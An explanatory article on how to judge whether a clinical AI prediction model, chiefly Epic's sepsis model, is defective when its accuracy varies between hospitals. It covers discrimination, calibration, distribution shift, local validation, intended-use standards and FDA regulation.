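# Judging whether an AI system is defective when it fails only in some deployment populations

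## What it means for a system to fail in some populations and not in others

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually test them before release on a large set of past cases. The mix of cases in that set is the test distribution. The deployment population is the people on whom a customer later uses the system, and they can differ from the test cases in age, illness, treatment and many other ways. A system can therefore pass its developer's test, work well at most of the places that use it, and fail at a few. Whether such a system is defective depends on which of several standards one applies. Much of the evidence comes from clinical prediction models, which estimate the chance that a patient has or will develop a disease.

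In an invented example, a company sells hospitals an alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The alert caught 80% of septic patients in the company's test, and the company sells it for "adult inpatients". Ten hospitals buy it, each with 100 septic patients a year, of whom staff working alone would catch 60 in time. Staff come to rely on the tool, so they catch the patients it flags and few others. Nine of the hospitals now catch 80 patients a year, while the tenth, a cancer centre, catches 50.

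| | Septic patients a year | Staff alone catch | Staff with the tool catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine hospitals | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Cancer centre | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| All ten together | 1,000 | 600 | 770 |

Together the hospitals catch 170 more patients than before, with nine of them catching 180 more between them and the cancer centre catching 10 fewer. Their combined rate is 77%, close enough to the 80% from the test that a company looking only at totals would notice little wrong. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that average figures can hide a decline in particular groups of patients. The cancer centre would have done better to leave the tool switched off, which raises the question of whether the tool is defective.

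The tenth hospital is a realistic case. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product, did worse where a larger share of patients had cancer. The researchers say one possible reason is that sepsis is hard to distinguish from other signs of illness in people who are already very sick.

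### The measures

A prediction model gives each patient a number, usually a probability. It may rank patients correctly by risk and still get the size of the risk wrong, so statisticians measure the two separately. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the condition.

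In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate discrimination and calibration with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, which depends only on how the patients are ranked, but even a woman at extreme risk would then look safe. A good AUROC at a new hospital is therefore weak reassurance when staff act on the size of the predicted probability.

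To act on a predicted risk, clinicians need a cutoff above which a patient counts as high risk. Three more measures describe how the system performs at that cutoff. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases. With a cutoff of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 of whom had cancer, and missed 20 others with cancer. Its sensitivity was therefore 95% (414 of 434), and its positive predictive value was 72% (414 of 578). A nurse who sees an alert needs the positive predictive value, because sensitivity is calculated only among patients who turn out to be ill, and nobody knows yet who they are.

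These figures don't show whether using the tool is better than not using it. A sensitivity of 50% is a problem at the cancer centre only because staff alone would have managed 60%, but the same tool would help at a hospital where staff caught 30%. Van Calster and colleagues include such a comparison in their guidance, calling a model harmful if decisions based on it turn out worse, on balance, than treating everyone or treating no one. They note that poor calibration at the cutoff can be enough to cause this.

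### How the frequency of a disease changes what an alert means

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, even when the model itself behaves identically everywhere. The formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ [sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)]

Sepsis rates differ a good deal between health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found sepsis in 7.1% of hospital encounters at a health system in Oregon and in 2.2% at one in Cleveland. Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% at both. Among 1,000 patients in Oregon, 71 have sepsis. The alert flags about 43 of them, along with 93 people who do not have it, so about 31% of alerts are right. Among 1,000 patients in Cleveland, 22 have sepsis. The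 alert flags 13 of them, along with 98 others, so about 12% of alerts are right. The model is the same, but a nurse in Cleveland has far more reason to start ignoring its alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar ratio in practice. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospital stays, and staff would have received six false alerts for every true one.

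The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, and there is some disagreement about whether that is justified. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the two as stable for practical purposes and leaves the exceptions aside as an advanced topic. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, think the exceptions are large enough to matter to a doctor. Tests go wrong mostly on borderline patients, who are close to the line between ill and well, and some populations have many more of these patients than others. In their example, a hypothetical test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each when researchers try it on plainly infected hospital patients and plainly uninfected ones, but 72% and 92% when they try it on the general population. If 10% of a family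 doctor's patients with the relevant symptoms have a bacterial infection, the hospital figures imply that a positive result is right 78% of the time, while the general-population figures imply 50%.

The evidence favours Usher-Smith and colleagues. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined a large sample of diagnostic studies and found that sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower where a disease was more common. The two sepsis sites fit the pattern for specificity. Wong and colleagues set the cutoff at each site to give 60% sensitivity, and specificity was 88% in Oregon, where sepsis was more common, and 96% in Cleveland. As a result, the predictive values were 26% and 20%, much closer together than the 31% and 12% expected if only the frequency of sepsis had differed. A hospital therefore cannot work out what to expect just by combining the developer's sensitivity and specificity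 with its own sepsis rate.

### Testing a model away from home

Statisticians distinguish tests of a model by where the data come from. In internal validation, the developer tests the model on patients from the population that supplied the training data. External validation uses data from a different place or time. Local validation tests the model on patients at the site deploying it (a single hospital, clinic or other organisation), both before use and again later.

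A model that does well in one external validation may still do poorly at another site. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which performance at a new site should fall given how it varied across the earlier ones, was 0.63 to 0.87. The model could therefore perform well or rather poorly at a new hospital, and a hospital that read only the pooled figure would not know this.

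### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the test distribution and the distribution of the data in deployment. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual classification of these shifts, based on X, the traits the model takes as input, and Y, the outcome it predicts.

- Covariate shift is a change in patients' traits, P(X), while the risk that goes with given traits, P(Y|X), stays the same. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones.
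- Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y), while patients with the outcome look as they did before, so that P(X|Y) is stable. Flu becomes more frequent in winter.
- Concept shift is a change in how traits relate to the outcome, P(Y|X), while the traits themselves keep their old distribution. A new treatment protocol alters which patients get worse.

The sepsis arithmetic above was a pure label shift, but Butler and colleagues hold that in healthcare several kinds of shift more often occur together. The cancer centre could easily have all three. Its case mix (the make-up of its patients by age, illness, severity and similar traits) may differ from that of the company's test hospitals. Sepsis may be more common at the centre. Chemotherapy also lowers white-cell counts, so a count that points to infection in one patient may only reflect the drugs in another.

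The kind of shift affects how hard the repair is. Dolin and colleagues note that when only the frequency of the outcome has changed, a hospital can often rescale the model's probabilities or move the cutoff without retraining. Rescaling will not repair a model that misreads a blood count. Some shifts do no damage because models are robust to some differences between patients, so a hospital whose patients look unusual has reason to test the model locally before it complains.

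### Failure and defect

A failure is any wrong result, such as a missed septic patient or an alert for someone who is well. With the tool in place, the ten hospitals still miss 230 septic patients a year, 180 at the nine hospitals and 50 at the cancer centre. Few people would call the 180 a sign that something is wrong with the product, since the company's own test had shown that it misses 20 septic patients in 100.

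A defect is a shortcoming for which a product's maker is responsible, so counting errors is not enough to establish one. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), for instance, ties defect to the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The 50 misses at the cancer centre are a reason to ask whether the model is defective, but they do not settle the question. The model may score cancer patients badly, and the hospital may have set the cutoff too high. Staff must also have changed how they worked, perhaps by no longer looking for sick patients themselves. A silent alert does not prevent a nurse from noticing a sick patient, so it cannot alone explain why the number of catches fell from 60 to 50. Whether the company should answer for that change is a separate question from whether its model ranks cancer patients well.

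A model can also have a weakness without causing harm. If the cancer centre had never bought the tool, it would not have harmed any patients there, but the model would have had the same weakness.

### The parties and the standards

Five parties have a stake in the answer. The developer makes the system, picks the test data and declares the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and population the system is for. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here each of the ten hospitals. It decides whether to buy the system and often where to set the cutoff. The choice of cutoff matters. Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of septic patients ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. Clinicians decide whether to act on an alert and how much to trust the absence of one. A regulator decides what a developer must show before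 selling the system and what anyone must check afterwards. Patients bear the consequences and generally have no say in which tool the hospital uses.

The company and the cancer centre also have different information. The company knows its test distribution but may never receive data from the cancer centre. The centre has that data but may never have compared the tool with its own staff. According to Wong and colleagues, health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them first.

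If the developer's own test were the measure, the matter would end quickly, because the tool passed. Four other standards compete with it:

- Under the intended-use standard, a system is defective if it falls short for the purpose, users and population that the developer declared, in this case adult inpatients.
- Under the place-of-use standard, each site judges the system by how it performs on that site's own patients.
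- Under the expectation standard, a system is defective if it is less safe than people may reasonably expect, given what it is and how the developer presents it.
- Under the worst-served-group standard, the system is only as good as its results for the group in which it does worst, which here may mean cancer patients at all ten hospitals.

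## How one sepsis model performed from hospital to hospital

These standards can give different verdicts only on a system that works better in some places than in others. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented example. Epic Systems sells patient-record software and had about 41% of the US inpatient market in 2025. It also offers prediction models to its customers, so hundreds of hospitals with little in common beyond their software ended up with the same sepsis model. Researchers at several of these hospitals have since compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients.

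### Version 1 and the Michigan study

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that gives a weight to each item in a patient's record (such as age, vital signs, laboratory values and drugs) and combines the weighted items into a score. During training, a penalty on large weights limits how closely the formula fits the quirks of the training patients. Epic did not change the weights after training, so every hospital ran the same formula. The software scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached the hospital's threshold.

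Epic's product sheet reported the model's AUROC as between 0.76 and 0.83, on data from three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* that Epic gave no single estimate and that reading the sheet requires institutional access.

The best-known outside test came from the University of Michigan. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred (67%). It caught the other 843, so about one in eight hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

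The team also found that staff had already given timely antibiotics to most of the septic patients whom the model flagged. Only 183 of the 2,552 septic patients (about 7%) had both an alert and late treatment, so an alert could have made a clear difference for them.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's range may come from the definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and the Michigan team on clinical criteria, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more septic patients. The AUROC would still have been 0.63, because it depends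 only on how the model ranks patients.

### Nine hospitals in one network

A single poor result might reflect something peculiar to Michigan. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) tested version 1 at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues later obtained each hospital's figures from the researchers, and the table lists them in order of how common sepsis was at each hospital.

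| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

At hospitals A and B, where most of the network's septic encounters occurred, the model ranked patients little better than chance. Both hospitals were large and had a lot of sepsis. Multiplying encounters by sepsis rates gives roughly 68,000 septic encounters across the nine hospitals, of which about 40,000, or 59%, were at A and B.

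The results were worse at hospitals with more cancer patients, more sepsis, and more patients with several illnesses at once. According to the University of Michigan, the researchers concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. A higher sepsis rate alone cannot explain the worse results, because the AUROC stays the same if sepsis becomes more frequent and the patients are otherwise alike. A high sepsis rate must therefore accompany some other difference, perhaps in how ill the patients without sepsis are. The link between sepsis rate and AUROC is also weak once hospitals A and B are excluded. Hospital E, for example, had more sepsis than hospital H and a much better AUROC. With only nine hospitals, and traits that tend to occur together, nobody can tell which trait made the results worse.

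The nine hospitals were more likely part of BJC HealthCare in St Louis than of Oregon Health & Science University, though this is an inference. Patel and colleagues list all nine under the Oregon university, but that is probably just where Lyons worked by the time the study came out. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) lists Lyons at Washington University in St Louis and includes BJC among its health systems. The Oregon university contributed only one hospital to the later test of version 2.

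Whichever network it was, the hospitals all belonged to one organisation, and results might vary more among unrelated hospitals. A rough prediction interval from these nine results runs from about 0.5 to about 0.8, which is too wide to be much use in predicting how well the model would perform at a tenth hospital.

### Emergency departments in Houston

In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested version 1 of the model on 145,885 visits from 2023 to the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston. The hospitals used a threshold of 6, which the researchers describe as Epic's recommendation, and the alert appeared in 4.9% of visits.

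Over the whole hospital stay, the alert appeared for 41.5% of patients with sepsis, but in half of those cases it came after the sepsis had begun. When the team counted only sepsis that occurred within six hours after an alert, sensitivity fell to 14.7%. Even that figure overstates the alert's performance, because the calculation excludes the 1,703 septic patients whose alert fell outside the six hours. If those patients count as missed, the alert gave timely warning of 550 cases out of 5,433, or 10%.

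About 59% of the Houston patients were Hispanic and 26% were Black, and the researchers think this difference from Epic's training population most likely affected the results. They did not report the alert's accuracy for each group, so their data do not show whether it did. Emergency departments also differ from hospital wards regardless of patients' ethnicity, because doctors there see patients early and often start treatment before much of the information the model uses is in the record.

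### The pooled results, and Epic's other tools

Patel and colleagues combined the outside tests of version 1 that reported an AUROC, which excluded the Houston study. Across 11 sites and 922,754 encounters, the pooled AUROC was 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, meaning that nearly all the variation between the results came from real differences between sites rather than chance. But with tens of thousands of encounters at each site, chance causes little variation, so even modest differences between sites would push heterogeneity close to 100%. The range of AUROCs, from 0.54 to 0.72, is a better guide to how much the sites differed.

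None of the 11 results reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. This suggests that the advertised figure was too high for hospitals in general, or that Epic had measured something easier. Any of the 11 sites could therefore complain that the product was worse than advertised. The model barely worked at hospitals A and B, and only they could add that complaint.

The pool is also narrower than its 11 sites suggest, because nine are the networked hospitals and the other two are groups of University of Michigan patients from overlapping periods. Results elsewhere have varied more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of version 1 with results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

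Another Epic model shows that a developer's average can be accurate overall and still mislead hospitals where the model performs worse. The Epic Deterioration Index predicts which patients on a ward will need intensive care or die. Its pooled AUROC in outside tests was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own three sites. But results at single sites ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 patients with COVID-19, to 0.85. Among seven hospitals in one health system, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

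Other Epic models also scored lower on average in outside tests than Epic had reported. The model for predicting death in the coming year averaged 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic reported, and the model for missed appointments averaged 0.62, compared with 0.77. The difference was smaller for unplanned readmission to hospital, where the model averaged 0.70, compared with 0.73. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, in which case the true averages would be even lower.

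### Version 2, tuned on each hospital's patients

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. It replaced the fixed formula with gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also changed what the model learns to predict. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 2 uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection together with failing organs. Hospitals can now adjust the model's parameters on records of their own past patients before they switch it on, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters for this.

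In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested tuned copies of version 2 at four health systems, on 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large tertiary centre, which takes complicated cases by referral. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed one safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little money or insurance. Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently, so the researchers could compare both models on the same patients.

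| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of septic patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who have sepsis, at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that begin in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Septic encounters excluded because sepsis began in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
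| Sensitivity if the excluded encounters count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Epic tested version 2 at three sites and found AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the outside results fell on both sides of that range, with Michigan just below it and Emory and MetroHealth well above. The range from Epic's three sites had again understated how much the model's performance varies between hospitals.

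The two tertiary centres, where most sepsis began after patients had left the emergency department, had the lowest AUROCs. Wong and colleagues think the model is probably better at recognising sepsis in people who arrive with an infection than in people who develop one during a long and complicated stay. That fits the pattern from the nine-hospital study. Version 2 was better, but hospitals with the most complicated patients still benefited least from it.

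The scores carried some information even before staff had visibly acted. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. But to find sepsis that will begin within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

#### Patients the model could not score in time

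The last two rows of the table concern a limitation that the AUROC does not reflect. Version 2's early scores are erratic for patients who have not yet had a complete blood count, a routine test that counts the different kinds of blood cell. Epic therefore advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless the result is available. Patients who meet the criteria for sepsis within that hour and before the blood count comes back never get a usable prediction, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

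At Michigan this removed 30% of septic encounters, so the 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining 70%. If the excluded patients count as missed, as they were in practice, the model caught 42% of all septic patients (60% of 70%). The same calculation gives 54% at Emory. An alert may matter less for someone who arrives obviously ill, but hospital staff who read "60% sensitivity" would still overestimate how many septic patients the tool will flag.

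Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw blood and get a result, depending on staffing, patient numbers and access to a laboratory. The same model could therefore be more useful at one hospital than at another with identical patients. A faster laboratory might help the slower hospital, but retraining the model would not.

#### The subgroup audit

Wong and colleagues also checked version 2 for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each site. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major departure from that pattern to suggest that the model performed unusually badly for any group. This is somewhat reassuring, but the audit did not separately examine patients with cancer or several illnesses, the traits associated with poor results in the nine-hospital study. A cancer centre considering version 2 would therefore learn little from the audit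 about its own patients.

### What a single national threshold would have done

Suppose Epic had told every hospital using version 2 to send an alert at 29, close to the average of the four scores that catch 60% of septic patients. Oregon would have caught the intended 60%. Emory and MetroHealth would have caught more, but with extra false alerts. Michigan would have caught fewer, because some of its septic patients scored between 14 and 28 and would no longer have set off an alert. A threshold of 14 everywhere would have caught 60% of Michigan's septic patients but sent many more false alerts to nurses at Emory and MetroHealth. A threshold of 37 everywhere would have reduced those false alerts but missed even more septic patients at Michigan.

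In the first case, Michigan's doctors might well have concluded that the product was faulty, although the same software with a lower threshold would have met the target. The problem would not have shown up in the AUROC. Tuning may even add to the need for local thresholds, because each hospital's tuned copy has its own parameters and a score of 20 may represent different risks at different hospitals.

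Many hospitals ran version 1 with an alert threshold of 6, so its results show how the same setting worked in different places. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations in the 2021 Michigan study and in 5% of emergency visits in Houston. Some of that gap is to be expected because the two groups of patients were very different, but staff at the two sites clearly had different experiences of the model.

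A fixed threshold can also stop suiting the hospital that chose it. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted version 1's alerts at 24 hospitals around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, with the same formula and a threshold of 6 throughout. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who were very ill. Even so, the University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

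### What tuning fixed and what it left

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at all four health systems in the 2026 study. On the same patients, AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. The lowest AUROC rose by 0.17 and the highest by 0.08, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.19 to 0.10. When both models were set to catch 60% of septic patients, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by version 1 had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for version 2.

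Local tuning is only one of several changes that could account for part of version 2's improvement over version 1. Version 2 is a different kind of model. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, which the researchers also used to judge both versions, and this probably put version 1 at a disadvantage. Version 1 had also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

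Separating the effect of the new design from the effect of tuning would require running version 1, an untuned version 2 and a tuned version 2 on the same patients. In the 2026 study, all four health systems had tuned the model before they began using it, so the results don't directly show how version 2 performs without tuning. An untuned copy might do almost as well, in which case the new design would account for most of the improvement, or its performance might vary from hospital to hospital as much as version 1's did.

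Small hospitals may not have enough data to tune Epic's sepsis model. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, which MetroHealth records in a little over four months. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would need seven years, and by then its oldest records might describe treatments and laboratory tests it no longer uses. It would have to tune on too little data, borrow data from elsewhere or use a version that the 2026 study did not test.

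By Epic's count, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

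## The view that a system should be judged against its stated intended use

Epic could not have tested version 2 of its sepsis model at 731 hospitals before first selling it, and every developer faces a similar limit. Many developers and regulators therefore consider it fair to judge a system against its stated intended use.

### The case for the declared use

Hospitals differ in ways nobody can list beforehand, and they keep changing after the system is sold. A developer held responsible for the system's performance at every possible site would never finish testing. But it can state which cases the system is for, test it on a fair sample of them, and publish the result.

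The standard also has to exist before the product is built. Engineers design to a requirement, and a hospital comparing two sepsis alerts needs to know what each is supposed to do. If products were judged by their results at whichever hospital did worst, almost every product would eventually count as defective, because with enough hospitals, one will have unusual patients or a badly chosen cutoff.

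Supporters add that a declaration of intended use lets both the maker and the buyer see who is responsible for what. Suppose a children's hospital installs the alert from the ten-hospital example, which the company sells for adult inpatients. Young children have faster heartbeats than adults, so the alert flags many who are well. On this view, the hospital has misused a sound product. Liability law is stricter on makers who could have foreseen the misuse, but the idea is clear enough as a rule for designing and buying systems.

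### Declared use in medicine and on the road

Device regulation in the United States is based on intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, most of them through a procedure called 510(k), in which the developer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the comparison covers intended use, technology and performance testing.

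In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA uses "validation" to mean evidence that the "particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". It asks developers to explain how their test data represent the intended population, and generally to test at sites other than those that supplied the training data. It considers one site generally too few and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Three sites is a low standard. Epic's figures for both versions of its sepsis model came from three sites, and neither range included the results outside researchers later found. The guidance is still a draft, though Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

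Makers of self-driving vehicles declare an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself, such as road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, treat this practice as part of ordinary safety engineering. Developers in many industries write a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. If a car's domain is limited to dry motorways, a skid on a snowy lane does not refute its safety case.

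A self-driving car can check many of the conditions in its stated intended use as it drives, because it has a speedometer, a map and sensors that detect rain. A sepsis alert can check that a patient is an adult, but a stated use of "adult inpatients" doesn't help a nurse recognise a patient whom the alert is likely to score inaccurately.

McDermid and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of broad declarations of intended use. A humanoid robot in a care home needs to limit its force around frail people, while the main protection for the same robot in a factory may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy. Engineers who assess a part without knowing where it will be used have to consider every possible use, which the researchers say is difficult even for an electric car motor. A prediction model sold to hundreds of hospitals is somewhat like such a part.

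### Epic's replies to its critics

Epic has defended its sepsis model by pointing to how customers are meant to use it. According to Healthcare IT News, the company objected after the 2021 Michigan study that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration, without the analysis and tuning that a hospital needs to do before deployment. Epic said each health system has to set thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user. It also said the model is meant to find harder-to-recognise patients whom staff might otherwise miss. Epic read the study as showing that the model would probably have identified 183 of these patients.

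The point about purpose is fair, since an alert that repeats what doctors already know is of little use, however many cases it catches. But the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, and only about one in 38 of these involved a patient whose sepsis doctors had missed. The point about tuning is weaker, because hospitals could adjust little in version 1 except the threshold, and changing the threshold would not have improved how the model ranked patients. The researchers also used a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

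According to the University of Michigan, one of the Michigan researchers granted that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis, because it defined sepsis differently. A statement of intended use therefore needs to define the outcome as well as the population. Otherwise, a hospital that wants early warning of sepsis may buy a model that predicts billing codes.

Epic responded similarly to the 2026 review of its prediction tools, which covered 22 studies at 34 sites. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that the current sepsis model has built-in local tuning. The spokesperson added that the review's call for local validation and customisation was "consistent with guidance Epic provides customers".

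The current model did better at the four health systems that tested it, which supports Epic's answer. But that answer also makes testing by the customer part of the product's intended use. By that standard, a hospital that skips the testing has not used the model as intended, even if it lacks the staff or the 35,000 patient encounters that Epic recommends for tuning.

### The tested population and the declared population

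People who defend a system by appealing to its intended use often confuse the test distribution with the declared population, which is everyone for whom the developer offers the system. In the ten-hospital example, the company tested its alert on a set of past patients and then sold it for adult inpatients, including those in cancer centres, burns units and maternity wards. The test results support the company's claim about adult inpatients only as far as those inpatients resemble the patients in the test.

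In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) ask developers to test a model on data that match its intended use. The developer first states when the model will make its predictions, for whom and for what purpose, and then looks for test data from that population and setting. Their example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built it on data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. That is the right test for use in Manchester, but a London hospital would need a new one, even though the model is the same. For use across the UK, researchers would have to test it at many British hospitals. If the results varied little, hospitals outside the test could have some confidence in it too. A further test in Australia and New Zealand adds little for a British buyer.

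Sperrin and colleagues object to calling any model "valid" without saying for whom. They also reject the common assumption that every model needs external validation. If a hospital builds a model for its own patients from a large, representative set of its own records, a careful internal test may be enough. Testing at several sites is useful when the declared population is spread across them.

Sometimes a hospital has too few records for a test. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the patients in an existing test and those at the new site a validation gap. They suggest describing it openly and, where possible, reweighting the test results to resemble the new site. Suppose the company's test included 1,000 septic patients, 30 of them with cancer, and the alert caught 785 of the 970 without cancer (81%) and 15 of the 30 with it (50%), for a total of 800, the advertised 80%. If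 nine in ten septic patients at the cancer centre have cancer, the expected sensitivity there is about 53% (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 81%). This estimate is rough because the test had only 30 cancer patients, and it assumes that the alert does as well on each group at the centre as it did in the test, but it would have been enough to warn the centre before it bought the alert.

### Declarations that are too wide or too narrow

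A model can't be judged against its stated intended use if the developer never says whom it is for. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the population of intended use. One model in the review, which came from tertiary centres, severely overestimated risks in a secondary care setting, where patients were older and the outcome was less common.

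A declaration can also be definite and still cover far more than the developer tested. With the words "adult inpatients", a company lays claim to most of the hospital market, whatever its test included. Even a test that samples the whole declared population fairly can hide a bad result in a small group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for how bad it can be:

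lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ the group's share of cases

If overall sensitivity is 80%, it could be as low as 60% in a group that makes up half of the septic patients, and zero in a group that makes up a fifth or less. The company's 80% therefore sets no minimum sensitivity for cancer patients unless they made up more than a fifth of the septic patients in the test. Walston and colleagues make the same point about official approval, which in the United States and Europe indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is safe for each group of patients.

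A very narrow statement of intended use can shift all the risk to the buyer. The company might offer its alert only "for hospitals that have confirmed its accuracy on their own patients". It could still sell the alert to every hospital, but none could complain of poor accuracy, because poor accuracy would prove that the hospital should not have switched the alert on.

The standard therefore works best when someone other than the developer checks the stated use against the evidence. For some software, no one in government does this. The Congressional Research Service explains that US law does not count certain programs as medical devices, including some that make recommendations to clinicians who can review the basis for themselves. The FDA has no authority over these programs.

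### What buyers can learn about cleared devices

When the FDA reviews a device, it usually publishes a summary of its decision, and researchers have used these summaries to see what developers tested. In the best-known early count, a Stanford team examined 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Developers had evaluated 126 of them (97%) only retrospectively, using existing records, according to the team's policy brief for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. For 72% of the devices, developers did not publicly report whether they had tested at more than one site. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which follows new patients as they arrive, according to the American Hospital Association's *Study Finds New Commercial AI Devices Often Lack Key Performance Data*.

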